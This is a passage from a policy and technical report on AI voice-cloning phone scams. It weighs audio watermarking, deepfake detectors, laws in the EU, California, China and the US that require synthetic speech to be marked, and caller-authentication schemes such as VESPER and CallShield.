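Wu and colleagues' system produces audio that is already marked, so no unmarked version exists first. They compared it with AudioSeal on two sets of test sentences, setting the detectors to wrongly flag no more than 0.1% of unmarked clips.

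| Average share of watermarks found | NeuMark-Native | AudioSeal |
|---|---|---|
| First set, ordinary processing (noise, filters, echo) | 96.1% | 92.0% |
| Second set, ordinary processing | 91.4% | 92.0% |
| First set, neural codecs | 60.5% | 44.5% |
| Second set, neural codecs | 49.0% | 42.2% |

The gain is real on neural codecs but doubtful elsewhere. The test speech was also poor. Transcription software got about 36% of the words wrong before watermarking, whereas Fish Audio reports an error rate of about 1% for its S2 model on English sentences from one of the same collections. A watermark might behave differently in speech good enough to fool a relative.

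The researchers trained only the watermark network and left VALL-E and its decoder unchanged. This makes the method easy to add to existing models, but it also leaves the original generator able to produce unmarked speech. The term "native" refers only to when the watermark is added. The method would therefore help a hosted service, whose customers never handle the components, much more than a model that anyone can download.

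An earlier system, TraceableSpeech, ties the two together more closely. It trains the watermark jointly with the codec and then trains the speech generator on the result, so the generator learns only from the watermarked system. In Wu and colleagues' tests, software that predicts listeners' ratings of naturalness gave TraceableSpeech 2.2, well below the 3.7 it gave VALL-E's unmarked output. Any change to the watermark also requires retraining the generator from scratch.

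Even a watermark built into the weights might not last, because people often alter downloaded models for innocent reasons. They fine-tune them (train them further, for example on a new language or voice) and quantize them (store the parameters less precisely to save memory). The small Qwen3-TTS model already has 19 fine-tuned and 29 quantized versions on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Fine-tuning rewards the model for better speech, so the watermark could fade unintentionally unless someone adds a reward for keeping it. Wu and colleagues tested altered recordings but not altered models, so their results don't settle how serious this would be.

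Even a durable mark would apply only to future releases, because nobody can add one to the copies of Qwen3-TTS that people have already downloaded.

### Which tools do scammers use?

There is very little evidence about the use of downloadable voice models in deceptive calls. The best-documented case, the Biden robocall, involved a hosted service. Microsoft found misuse of its VibeVoice model but didn't say whether any of it was fraud. The FBI doesn't break down its figures for AI-related complaints by software, and victims are unlikely to know which program generated the voice they heard.

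A list of solved cases would also be misleading. Hosted services keep records that help investigators identify the tool, while a model on a private computer leaves only the audio. Solved cases will therefore tend to involve hosted services, even if most scammers don't use them. Download counts don't help either, since they include audiobook makers, researchers and computers that fetch the same file every time they restart.

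The usual reply to the problem of open models is that many offenders use whatever is easiest. The Consumer Reports researcher behind the 2025 test agreed, telling Claburn that safeguards on hosted services are worthwhile even though open-source tools exist. The New Hampshire case supports this argument. The magician Kramer hired used a commercial website that required a credit card, and Kramer seems to have put no effort into choosing the voice software, although he put some into the caller ID.

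But Kramer had no reason to avoid the hosted service. If watermarks started to trigger warnings on victims' phones, scammers would have a reason to switch to a model they could download. Switching might not be hard. Willison, a software developer, cloned his own voice with Qwen3-TTS on a web page, without installing anything, and Hugging Face lists 79 web apps that use the small Qwen model. Those apps are hosted too, so their operators could add marks or keep logs. Not every scammer needs technical skill, either. Kramer got an acquaintance to make his recording, and one person could set up the software for a whole call centre of fraudsters.

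The effect of scammers moving to unmarked tools can be estimated, though the inputs here are guesses. Suppose 60% of AI-voice scams now come from hosted services, and all of those services start marking their output. If half of the scammers using them switch to unmarked tools, 60% × 50% = 30% of AI-voice scams still carry a mark, the same share assumed in the earlier example of 100,000 calls. If 90% switch, the share falls to 6%.

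Watermarking might be worthwhile even if only 6% of AI-voice scams carried a detectable watermark, because adding one costs little and the scammers who still use watermarking tools may be careless enough for investigators to catch. However, a missing watermark would be a poor basis for reassurance, because a phone that displayed "no AI voice detected" whenever it found none would be wrong about 94 of every 100 AI-voice scams.

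### Detecting speech that carries no mark

Jin writes that listeners can no longer reliably tell synthetic speech from real speech in most languages. When a scammer uses an unmarked synthetic voice, the remaining option is therefore to use general detectors.

Detectors have to be trained to recognize AI-generated speech, and they may do worse on a newly released speech engine than on those in their training data. New engines arrive constantly. In September 2026, Hugging Face's *Open TTS Leaderboard* (2026) called the pace of open releases "incredible".

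Phone lines also make detection harder. ElevenLabs' own classifier recognised the Biden recording only after Pindrop had cleaned it up. This single case doesn't establish an error rate, but it shows why a vendor's accuracy on clean files is a poor guide to its accuracy on calls. The relevant error rate is for speech that has passed through a mobile codec, noise suppression and a bad connection, including speech from engines the detector wasn't trained on.

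Suppose a detector coped with all that well enough to catch 90% of synthetic voices while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones. In the earlier example of 100,000 calls, it would flag:

- 4,500 of the 5,000 lawful AI calls;
- 90 of the 100 AI-voice scams;
- 949 of the 94,900 calls from people using their own voices.

The detector would catch three times as many scams as the watermark did in that example, because it works whatever software the scammer uses. But only 90 of the 5,539 calls it flagged, or 1.6%, would be AI-voice scams. Even with a perfect detector, the share would be only 2%, the same as calculated earlier for universal marking.

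Detectors make more sense where an artificial voice is suspicious in itself. Rahul Sood, Pindrop's chief product officer, told Axios (*AI voice-cloning scams*, 2025) that scammers target companies' call centres to take over accounts. If a bank detects a synthetic voice on a call from someone claiming to be a customer, it can ask another security question, so a false alarm delays a real customer by a minute. Pindrop sells detection to such companies, but the reasoning holds regardless of that interest.

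For people at home, phone software can look for signs of fraud in what the caller says, whatever the voice sounds like. Google's scam detection for Pixel phones analyzes the call on the device and warns the user when the caller's requests resemble a known fraud. Several of the scripts in the Speechify complaint contain requests it could flag. In one, a supposed boss can't take calls and wants photographs of gift card codes. In another, a supposed grandchild needs bail money within minutes and begs the grandmother not to tell Mom and Dad.

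Such a warning doesn't depend on who made the voice or whether it carries a mark. It could also have helped the woman who lost her cats, but it would probably have missed the Biden message, which didn't involve a request for money. It will sometimes be wrong, because real grandchildren have accidents and ask for money in a panic. The grandmother can check by hanging up and calling the number she already has for him.

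## Laws and proposed rules that require synthetic speech to be marked

Until recently, developers decided whether their software would mark the speech it generates. The European Union, China and California now require marks on much synthetic speech, and the United States has separate rules for phone calls that use an artificial voice.

These laws impose different kinds of duty. A spoken disclosure rule requires the caller to tell the listener that the voice is artificial. A marking rule requires a machine-readable mark, such as a watermark, which only someone running a detector can identify. A consent rule forbids artificial-voice calls to people who haven't agreed to receive them, even if the caller discloses that the voice is artificial.

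### The European Union's AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act imposes several duties that can apply to a cloned voice. A company that offers speech-generating software must mark the output in a machine-readable way and make a detector available. A company whose software holds conversations must make sure people know they are talking to AI. Anyone who makes a deepfake for professional purposes must disclose that it is artificial.

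For phone calls, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) suggest an explicit spoken statement at the start, with reminders in longer conversations where appropriate. A distinctive tone isn't enough by itself. A watermark isn't either, because the listener can't perceive it. The guidelines aren't binding, but they show how the Commission interprets the law.

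Scammers would often fall outside the rule on conversations. A recorded message isn't a conversation, and when a scammer converts his own voice live, the victim is still talking to a person. The deepfake rule fits both cases better. It exempts private use, but the Commission treats any activity that regularly earns a person money as professional, so a career scammer seems to be legally required to disclose that the voice is fake. The EU's code of practice calls for this disclosure at the beginning of the audio and in plain language, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026).

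The duty on software companies is more practical, because it doesn't rely on the scammer's honesty. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out one way to comply. For audio, a company attaches signed metadata, adds an inaudible watermark and offers a free detector. A phone call discards the metadata, so only the watermark could reach the recipient.

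Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that its own methods are adequate. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have approved the code. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*.

The EU's marking duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation, published on 24 July, gave systems already on the market until 2 December. Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* gives 2 February 2027 as the date for making watermark detection work across different companies' systems. By early December 2026, the duty had covered older voice services for only a few days, too short a time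 to judge compliance.

Live synthetic speech needs a mark too, with one possible exception. The European Commission would let a company omit the mark from content that software generates in real time and nobody records, if marking isn't technically feasible and the audience knows that the content is artificial. Its examples are video games and virtual reality. A phone assistant that introduces itself as AI might qualify, but a voice-conversion service would have trouble qualifying because it can't promise that its customers will tell the people they call that the voice is artificial.

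The Commission also exempts custom voices that let people with disabilities communicate. In the earlier example of 100,000 calls in a relative's voice, this would remove the mark from the only legitimate marked call, made by someone using a clone of their own lost voice, and the three remaining marked calls would all be scams. But a voice service would need a way to confirm that a customer qualified, or scammers would claim the exemption too.

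The Commission writes that companies shouldn't process information about a recording's creator in order to mark it. A watermark could then lead investigators to the voice service but not to the customer's account. An account code could have been the fastest way to find the magician Kramer hired. Investigators could still ask the service for its records, but the code of practice makes logging optional.

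The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies. It covers foreign companies if people use their output in the EU, but the Commission says that incidental or unauthorised use there doesn't by itself bring a company under the Act. A voice service that sells only outside the EU may therefore fall outside the Act when a scammer uses it to call someone in Paris.

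### Downloadable models under EU law

The AI Act requires open-source systems, such as a ready-to-use speech program, to mark their output like any other system, but the requirement doesn't cover a bare model that someone must first build into a system. Many releases contain both the weights and the code to run them, so it may be hard to say whether the requirement applies.

According to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, the first draft of the code of practice suggested that developers of open-weight models encode marks in the weights during training. In the final text, Bontcheva and colleagues only encourage developers to build watermarking into their models. Open-source developers may also use their documentation to advise against stripping metadata marks, while other companies must prohibit their customers from doing so.

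The human rights group WITNESS (2026) objected to the second draft because people determined to spread disinformation would face "zero friction". It wanted developers to add marks during training, people who fine-tune a model to preserve them where feasible, and sites that host models to make sure the marks are present. The proposal is reasonable, but fine-tuning might still erase a watermark built into a speech model's weights.

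### California's duty on sites that host models

California has adopted a version of the hosting rule. Its AI Transparency Act at first covered only companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. These companies must offer a free detector and put a hidden disclosure in audio, images and video. They must also let users add a disclosure that people can perceive, but scammers will not choose to add one.

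The hidden disclosure must include the company's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link. This requirement would help investigators more than the EU's rules do, but the message in a watermark like AudioSeal's is far too short to give every recording its own identifier.

A 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed the Act's start from January to 2 August 2026 and extended it to other businesses in stages. From 1 January 2027, a site that lets Californians download the code or weights of generative AI systems may not knowingly offer a system that doesn't add the required disclosures. A site such as Hugging Face would then have to decide whether it could still offer Qwen3-TTS in California, since the model's documentation doesn't mention a watermark.

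This rule applies to the hosting sites where most people get open-weight models, but it would still leave gaps. A site could presumably keep hosting Chatterbox, whose default watermark is easy to leave out. A site may also not know whether an obscure model marks its output. People who already have the files can keep and share them, and foreign sites may ignore the California rule.

The Act also requires a company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the marking. Revoking the licence could stop a business with a contract, but it has no effect on a scammer who runs a copy of the software on their own computer.

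The federal government could still try to overturn the Act. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so California's requirements stand unless a court, Congress or a valid federal rule displaces them.

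### China's audible and hidden labels

China's labelling rules, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require synthetic speech to carry an audible label and a hidden one. The audible label can be a spoken notice or a rhythm, which the national standard defines as "AI" in Morse code (short-long, short-short). The hidden label goes in the file's metadata. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them.

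The compulsory hidden label would be lost on a phone call, because it sits in a part of the file that the network discards. The audible label would get through, but a customer can ask for a recording without it by accepting responsibility for labelling. The service must then keep a record of the request for at least six months. That record might be more useful against phone fraud than either label, because it could help identify the person who ordered the voice.

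The rules apply to online services, so they don't clearly cover a developer who only publishes model weights. Alibaba released Qwen3-TTS about four months after the rules took effect, apparently without a watermark.

### American rules for artificial voices on calls

In February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. As the Congressional Research Service explains, someone who uses such a voice in a robocall generally needs the recipient's prior consent. The message must identify the caller at the start and give a contact number, but it doesn't have to mention AI. State attorneys general and recipients can sue violators for $500 to $1,500 per call.

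The ruling regulates the call instead of the software, so unlike the marking laws, it applies equally to a voice from ElevenLabs and one from a downloaded model. It also requires no new technology, although a recipient who sues still has to show that the voice was artificial.

It less clearly covers a scam aimed at one person, though the fraud itself is illegal either way. The Congressional Research Service writes that a call in a cloned voice wouldn't legally be a robocall unless the caller also used an autodialler, which it considers unlikely in a targeted scam. But the 1991 Act restricts calls that use an autodialler *or* an artificial voice, so a scammer who dials a mobile by hand and plays a cloned voice seems to break it. If the scammer converts his own voice live, a court would have to decide whether the result is artificial, since a person is speaking.

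In August 2024 the FCC proposed requiring callers to say at the start of a call that it used AI, and requiring anyone asking for consent to make clear that the consent covered AI-generated calls. The FCC also proposed to protect people with disabilities who use an artificial voice to speak on the phone. It does not appear to have adopted the disclosure requirement. The Congressional Research Service's May 2026 description of how AI-generated robocalls are regulated covers the February 2024 ruling but mentions no duty to disclose the use of AI.

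The Quashing Unwanted and Interruptive Electronic Telecommunications Act (QUIET Act, H.R. 1027) would write a similar duty into law. Anyone who makes a robocall that uses AI to imitate a human would have to disclose this at the beginning of the call. The bill would also double the maximum penalties for using AI to impersonate someone with intent to defraud. The disclosure duty excludes calls made with equipment that needs substantial human intervention, so it might not apply to a scammer who dials victims one at a time.

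Another bill, H.R. 334, would require AI-generated messages to identify the caller and state a phone number or address. It would also require the calling system to release the line within five seconds of receiving a signal that the recipient has hung up. By May 2026 this Congress had held no hearings specifically on robocalls. Both bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

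### Who has to look for the mark

The STIR/SHAKEN mandate required the company originating a call to sign it and the company receiving it to verify the signature. The marking laws impose no equivalent duty to verify marks in phone calls.

| Rule | Who must mark or disclose | Who must check a phone call |
|---|---|---|
| STIR/SHAKEN mandate | The originating provider signs the number | The terminating provider |
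| EU AI Act | Software companies mark; professional users disclose deepfakes | Nobody |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Companies with over a million monthly users | Nobody |
| China's labelling rules | Online AI services | Nobody |
| FCC ruling of February 2024 | Nobody, but the caller needs consent | Nobody |
| QUIET Act (proposed) | The caller | Nobody |

The European Commission writes that businesses that only transmit other people's content are not responsible for marking it under the AI Act. The Commission doesn't name phone companies, but the description fits them. It strongly encourages such businesses to preserve marks and help people detect them.

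The Act requires companies to inform people no later than their "first exposure" to the content. For hidden marks, the Commission interprets "first exposure" as the moment when someone opens a detector to check a recording. That may suit a journalist with a suspicious file, but a grandmother who hears what sounds like her grandson crying on the phone is unlikely to stop and look for the right detector.

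California and China both require some businesses to check for marks. From 2027, large online platforms in California will have to check content for provenance data and show users what they find, but the Act doesn't count telecommunications services as large online platforms. Starting in 2028, handset makers must let users attach a hidden disclosure to genuine recordings they make, but the makers don't have to detect disclosures in other people's recordings.

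Chinese platforms must check the metadata of files that users post. If they find a hidden label, they must tell the public that the content is AI-generated. They must also add a warning when the user declares that the content is AI-generated, or when the platform finds other traces of synthesis. This is the strongest checking duty of the three because unmarked audio can still get a warning, but it applies to posts, not calls.

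American phone companies have other duties to screen calls. Since December 2025, they have had to block calls that display numbers on "do not originate" lists, such as a bank's incoming-only line, according to the Congressional Research Service. But they can check a number without listening to the call, so if lawmakers want to require checks for watermarks, the handset is the better place to do them.

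The EU's rules could make it easier for phone makers to detect synthetic voices. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage companies to release detectors that run on ordinary devices, including phones where feasible. If companies also meet the February 2027 deadline for working with one another's watermarks, a phone maker could adopt one detector for many voices. Adoption would be voluntary, however, and existing watermarks may not survive the call.

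### Why require marks that scammers can avoid?

Scammers will mostly ignore rules on spoken disclosure and consent, because those rules rely on the caller to comply. A machine-readable mark can still work against a scammer who doesn't choose tools carefully and uses a speech service that complies with the law.

Supporters also value the laws as a way to hold people accountable. The Truth in Caller ID Act requires proof of wrongful intent, while the consent rule requires only an artificial voice and a lack of consent, which makes a case easier to prove. A watermark could supply evidence that the voice was artificial. Under the EU code, a company that closes and withdraws its own detector without a replacement must give the detector to the authorities so that they can still check old recordings.

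But a clear offence deters people only if they expect to be punished. Between January 2018 and November 2023, the FCC referred nine robocall cases to the Justice Department to collect unpaid fines, and the department actively pursued two, according to the Congressional Research Service. In a settlement announced in 2024, a company accused of facilitating billions of illegal robocalls agreed to a $10 million penalty, but payment was suspended because the company couldn't afford it. Voice services with offices and paying customers are easier to fine, which is another argument for putting the duty on them.

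These rules mostly burden lawful callers who weren't deceiving anyone, though the burden on each business is probably modest. A pharmacy has to obtain consent, keep records and perhaps change its script, and some patients will hang up when they hear that the caller is AI. A small software company has to maintain both a watermark and a detector.

Disclosure by lawful AI callers could make scam calls easier to find. In the earlier example of a general detector, only 1.6% of the flagged calls were AI-voice scams, mainly because lawful AI calls also triggered it. If every lawful AI caller disclosed the AI voice at the start of the call, no scammer did, and the phone ignored calls with a disclosure, it would flag only the 90 scam calls and 949 calls from people speaking in their own voices. The share of scams would rise to 90 ÷ 1,039, or 8.7%.

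The disclosures would help a better detector much more. With a false alarm rate of 0.1% instead of 1%, it would wrongly flag about 95 human callers, and nearly half of its warnings would be correct (90 ÷ 185). Without the disclosures, only about 2% of its warnings would be correct, because most of the calls it flagged would be lawful AI calls.

Scammers could also adapt to a disclosure rule. One posing as a bank could open with "I'm your bank's AI assistant", which many customers would find normal. That wouldn't work for someone posing as a grandchild in tears, so the rule may help most with the calls in which a cloned voice matters most. It would also need a detector, and a good enough one may not exist yet. Bontcheva and colleagues left general detectors out of the code's compulsory measures because they weren't considered mature enough to meet the law's standards.

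## Systems that authenticate the genuine caller

A scammer can avoid a watermark by running voice software that doesn't add one, but he can't produce a signature that requires a bank's secret key. Several systems therefore have the genuine caller prove something about himself or his phone, instead of marking synthetic speech. A fake call then stands out because it lacks that proof. STIR/SHAKEN already works this way for phone numbers, and the designs below are meant to prove more than the number.

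| Design | What it proves | Who vouches |
|---|---|---|
| Branded calling | The name that belongs with the number | The caller's phone company or a branding vendor |
| VESPER and the Verifiable Voice Protocol | That a vetted party has a right to the number and signed the call or authorised the signer | The company that assigned the number, and separate vetting firms |
| CallShield | That the calling device holds a secret it shares with the recipient | The caller and the recipient themselves |
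| OriginStory | That a human being spoke into the microphone | The microphone's maker |

Two scams make a useful test. In one, a man claims to be from the victim's bank and wants her to move her savings to a "safe" account. He may well use his own voice. In the other, a grandmother gets a call from an unknown number and hears her grandson's cloned voice saying he has broken his phone and borrowed someone else's.

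### A verified name next to the number

Phone companies have displayed callers' names for decades. The recipient's provider looks up the calling number in a third party's CNAM (caller ID name) database and shows whatever name it finds. When the FCC asked in 2023 about using them to supply trusted names, the companies that replied broadly agreed that these databases were too unreliable. The FCC's *Improving Verification and Presentation of Caller Identification Information* (2025), a draft notice, cites complaints that the databases often conflict with one another and that some callers plant misleading names in them.

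Branded calling gets the name from the caller's side instead. The standard for it, Rich Call Data (RCD), lets the originating provider send a name with the call and, optionally, a logo, photo, location or reason for calling. The IETF published the final version in July 2025. If the provider puts these details in a signed token, the recipient's provider can check that nobody changed them on the way.

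Like an attestation level, the signature doesn't guarantee that the name is accurate. Under the ATIS standard for RCD, the originating provider is supposed to vet the information, but the attestation level (A, B or C) still applies only to the number. Several companies, including Hiya, Twilio and TransUnion, also sell their own branded calling products, and the FCC couldn't determine how much those products use RCD.

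Branded calling would help somewhat against the scammer who poses as a bank. A customer who always sees her bank's name and logo might distrust a call that shows only a local number. But the scammer could register a company with a name like "Account Security Department" and ask a provider to verify it, and the displayed name would be accurate. Branded calling would help less against the scammer who poses as a grandson, because a stranger's name on the screen fits his story about a borrowed phone.

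Surveys suggest that people are more likely to answer a call that shows a name. In one that the FCC cites, 73% said they would answer a call that showed the caller's name, and adding a logo and the reason for the call raised this only to 78%. TransUnion, which sells branded calling, says customers are up to 105% more likely to answer a branded call, but "up to" gives a maximum, not a typical effect. If the effect is real, a verified name would also be valuable to a scammer who can get one.

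### The FCC's caller-name proposal

Some phones show a tick or similar symbol when a call arrives with an A-level attestation. The FCC worries that people take the symbol to mean the call is safe. In October 2025 it proposed requiring terminating providers that send this indicator to a customer's phone to also send verified information about the caller's identity, including at least a name.

As the Federal Register (2025) summary explains, the proposal would not require any provider to show the A-level indicator, so a provider could comply by dropping the symbol and sending no names. According to *FCC Proposes Tougher Standards for Call Labeling and Foreign Originated Calls*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the FCC asked whether the rule would cause providers to stop sending the indicator. It also sought comment on a broader alternative that would require RCD for all calls on internet-based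 networks.

Originating providers would have to use "reasonable measures" to check the names they send, and the FCC asked what should count as reasonable. According to TLP's *FCC Releases Adopted FNPRM and Public Notice Proposing to Enhance Robocall Protections* (2025), "originating provider" would for this purpose include branding vendors and anyone else who collects the information at the caller's end. Without this definition, a phone company could blame its vendor for a false name.

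The National Consumer Law Center and two allied groups told the FCC in January 2026 that caller names might eventually be useful, but that its proposal relies on a weak assumption that A-signed calls are unlikely to mislead anyone about the number. Rented numbers and false attestations undermine that assumption, and the groups want the FCC to deal with both first. Their argument is the stronger one, because a provider that gives an A without checking the number is unlikely to check the name more carefully.

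Comments closed in February 2026, and the FCC does not appear to have adopted the caller-name rules by early December. It has finalized the part of the same notice on how people withdraw consent to robocalls. Those changes took effect on 25 November, according to *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*, another Wiley alert.

### Evidence that others can check

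With branded calling, the recipient's provider has to trust that the signer gave the correct name. Two drafts submitted to the IETF would let the provider check evidence from other parties. The IETF has not adopted either draft as a standard.

Wendt and Sliwa (2025), in *VESPER*, build on the delegate certificates that the FCC wants to accept as grounds for an A. For a bank, the process would run as follows:

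1. The company that assigns the bank its number issues a token confirming the bank's right to use it.
2. A "claim agent", a firm that vets callers, checks the bank's name and logo and issues a second token.
3. The bank takes both tokens to a certification authority, which gives it a certificate limited to that number and those details.
4. The authority or the bank enters the certificate in a public log and gets a receipt.
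5. The bank signs its own calls with the certificate, and the recipient's provider checks the signature, the limits and the receipt.

The log addresses one of Brown and Grubbs' criticisms of STIR/SHAKEN, that outsiders can't easily spot a wrongly issued certificate. A bank could watch the log for certificates in its own name. But VESPER deliberately does not specify how claim agents vet anyone, and the July 2025 version is unfinished. Its security section reads "TODO", and a note in the text leaves open whether claim agents should have to register at all.

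The Verifiable Voice Protocol (VVP), described in the draft *Verifiable Voice Protocol* (Hardman, 2026), relies on a "dossier", a collection of signed evidence that an organisation prepares in advance. Each call carries a short-lived token that links to the dossier and, in the draft's example, expires after 30 seconds. The draft pays particular attention to call centres. If a bank hires one, the bank's dossier must show that the bank holds the number and has authorised the call centre to sign for it. The verifier can therefore hold the bank accountable even though another firm placed the call. SHAKEN has trouble with this arrangement because the signer may know the call centre but not who owns the number.

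VVP can also work in reverse and prove who has answered a call. This could help with callback scams, where the victim rings a number that belongs to the scammer, but only if the victim looks at the name on the screen and knows which name to expect.

Hardman works for Provenant, which has an interest in the approach, and his claims that VVP is cheaper and more private than the alternatives are still unproven. But his criticism that existing systems offer no independent proof is fair.

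Either draft would make it harder to pose as a particular bank, because the scammer would need false evidence from someone the verifier trusts. A scammer using a generic name like "Account Security Department" could still assemble a truthful dossier. Neither draft would help the grandmother much, because her grandson could in principle get credentials for his own number but not for a stranger's phone.

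### A shared secret hidden in the conversation

CallShield, whose watermark came up earlier, puts the proof in the sound of the call. It can therefore cross an old phone line that strips out a signed token. The two parties exchange a secret key beforehand, for instance when a customer registers with a bank or when relatives meet. During a call, their phones hide four messages in the speech:

1. The caller's phone sends a short start signal.
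2. The recipient's phone replies with a challenge, which includes a random number that it has just generated.
3. The caller's phone combines the challenge with the key and sends back a 128-bit code.
4. The recipient's phone does the same calculation and, if the codes match, confirms.

A recording of an earlier call is useless to a scammer because each call has a new challenge. A perfect voice clone is useless too, because the answer depends on the key, not the voice. In the tests, no attacker without the key got through, as expected from the cryptography.

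Rabhi and colleagues used phone recordings from a collection that covers about 260 hours and 543 American speakers. In tests of the full exchange, they counted a run as successful only if all four steps worked. The phones could make up to three attempts, either keeping the watermark strength the same or raising it each time. In the results below, the distortion affected a fifth of each message.

| Simulated line | First attempt | Three attempts, same strength | Three attempts, rising strength |
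|---|---|---|---|
| No distortion | 86.4% | 93.4% | 99.2% |
| High frequencies removed | 70.0% | 85.6% | 98.2% |
| High and low frequencies removed | 62.2% | 75.0% | 95.0% |

The last row is the most worrying because a phone line removes high and low frequencies throughout a call, while that test removed them from only a fifth of the speech. When Rabhi and colleagues filtered 80% of the speech, bit accuracy at the normal watermark strength fell to 83.5%. CallShield sends its two long messages as 511 bits each and can repair up to 55 errors per message. At 83.5% accuracy, each would contain about 84 errors, so most messages would fail. The highest strength would reduce this to about 36 errors, few enough to repair, but would make the watermark easier to hear. The researchers consider such severe filtering uncommon on real networks, and they may be right, but they didn't test any actual phone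 codec.

CallShield is also slow. At 25 bits a second, the four messages and the patterns that mark where each one begins take about 46 seconds:

(511 + 511 + 31 + 31 + 4 × 15) ÷ 25 ≈ 46.

The measured time was 54.8 seconds when the first attempt worked and averaged 62.5 seconds with three attempts, up to a maximum of 106. The challenge needs about 20 seconds of the recipient's speech, and the answer needs about 20 seconds of the caller's. Silence caused some of the failures, so the process could take longer in a real conversation where one person mostly listens.

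A bank could set up the key through its app and tell customers that its calls always authenticate. If someone impersonated the bank, the customer's phone would soon detect that no start signal had come, so she could become suspicious without waiting a minute. But the signal would also be missing from a plumber's call, so she would have to remember what her bank had promised.

CallShield is less useful against a scammer who clones a grandson's voice to call his grandmother. She may share a key with her real grandson, but it is on his phone, which the caller says is broken. The real grandson would also fail the check from a borrowed phone, so she learns very little from a failure. A cloned voice would pass if a thief had the grandson's unlocked phone, because CallShield authenticates the device and not the person speaking. A family password would serve her better, because the grandson can remember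 it without his phone.

### A microphone that certifies a human voice

In April 2024, the FTC named OriginStory one of the winners of its Voice Cloning Challenge, a competition for ways to protect people from cloned voices. The team, led by researchers at Arizona State University, proposed a microphone with extra sensors that pick up signals from the throat and mouth while a person speaks. If those signals match the sound, the device marks the recording as human speech. Text-to-speech software doesn't produce these signals, so its output wouldn't qualify.

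The idea's current status is unclear. No phone on sale appears to include it, and there seem to be no published figures on how well its mark survives a phone call.

The design would do nothing to stop someone who poses as a bank employee using his own voice, because the microphone would correctly certify him as human. The certificate could even make things worse if customers took it as a sign of honesty.

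Certifying human speech looks more promising against a scammer who clones a grandson's voice, since speech generated from text would arrive without a certificate. With voice conversion, however, the scammer speaks into a microphone and software then changes his voice. If the certifying mark survived the conversion, the recipient's phone would certify the clone as human. The mark would therefore have to survive phone codecs and noise suppression but break under voice conversion, which is difficult because all three alter the sound while keeping the words. Calls from older phones would also lack a certificate, so a scammer could explain its absence by claiming to have borrowed an older phone.

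### Why the scammer's software no longer matters

Authenticating the genuine caller works whether the scammer downloads Qwen3-TTS, pays for a hosted service or imitates the voice himself, because none of these gives him the bank's key. It also relies on banks, which benefit when customers can recognise their calls, rather than on scammers, who have no reason to label their voices as artificial.

OriginStory is a partial exception, since what it certifies is the absence of voice software and not the identity of the caller.

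But the same incentive also makes false proofs valuable. A scammer would look for the laxest firm that could issue one, just as scammers have found phone companies that give out A-level attestations with few checks. VESPER and VVP spread the vetting among more parties and leave better records, but someone still has to turn scammers away. CallShield avoids the problem because nobody vouches for strangers, so it can't authenticate a first call from a hospital or a new employer.

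Coverage is the other inherited problem. Names, VESPER certificates and VVP tokens all travel in the message that sets up the call, so an older link can remove them just as it removes an ordinary signature. Many genuine callers would also have no credentials. Take the earlier example of 100,000 calls in a relative's voice, of which ten are scams, and suppose that no scammer can authenticate:

| Genuine calls that authenticate | Genuine calls without proof | Chance that a call without proof is a scam |
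|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49,995 | 0.02% |
| 99% | about 1,000 | 1% |
| 99.9% | about 100 | 9% |
| 99.99% | about 10 | 50% |

A valid proof reassures the recipient from the first day, whatever other callers do, but a missing proof is a useful warning only when nearly every genuine call has one. A national phone network may never reach that level, but one bank could, on calls to its own customers, if it authenticated every call without exception.

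### Privacy, anonymous calls and small callers

Some people have good reasons not to give their names. A domestic violence shelter may hide even its number, and a caller to a crisis line or a newspaper may not want to leave a record. The Consumer Access & Choice Coalition, a group of small internet calling companies, told the FCC that mandatory names would threaten anonymous speech and create new stores of personal data for thieves to steal. (Its members take part anonymously, as Roth Jackson's *FCC Robocall Proceeding* (2026), an article from a law firm allied with the coalition's own lawyers, explains.)

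The FCC's main proposal would affect anonymous callers less than this suggests. A call without a name could still go through, but the recipient's phone couldn't show the symbol for an A-level attestation. The alternative that requires RCD for all calls would be a more serious threat to these callers. Either way, people may stop answering calls without names. In one survey the FCC cites, 92% of consumers already assume unidentified calls are fraudulent, so the shelter's calls could go unanswered even if nobody blocks them.

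The coalition suggests generic labels for individuals instead of legal names. VESPER could support something similar, because a claim agent can log a hash (a fingerprint of the data) instead of the data, and a caller can prove that a vetted party holds the number without naming that party. This seems a sensible compromise for the shelter if the vetting firm keeps its records safe. A generic label wouldn't help anyone recognise a grandson, though, and a scammer with a rented number might qualify for the same one.

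Signed names would also worsen the privacy problem that Brown and Grubbs found in stored call tokens, because a leaked token would tie a named person or organisation to the call. Providers could reduce the risk by keeping tokens only briefly and by deleting the name once the call ends, since traceback needs only the number and the signer. CallShield limits this risk most because it keeps identity out of the phone network entirely.

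The Cloud Communications Alliance's *Summary of Caller Identification Further Notice* says that companies' own branded-calling products can be expensive and lack a uniform design. A bank can pay for vetting and a logo on every network more easily than the dentist in Washington can. If large companies buy branding and small ones don't, the dentist's plain number will look more suspicious than it does today, even though his calls haven't changed.

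A common standard should lower the price, and the FCC would require only a name, which the dentist's phone company presumably already has on his account. That reply is fair for a business with one provider, but weaker for one that rents its number from one company and places its calls through another, because the second company has to check whether the name and number belong together. Small providers add that they can't control what appears on the screen. Handset makers decide that, so a dentist could pay to have his name verified and still call patients whose phones don't show it.
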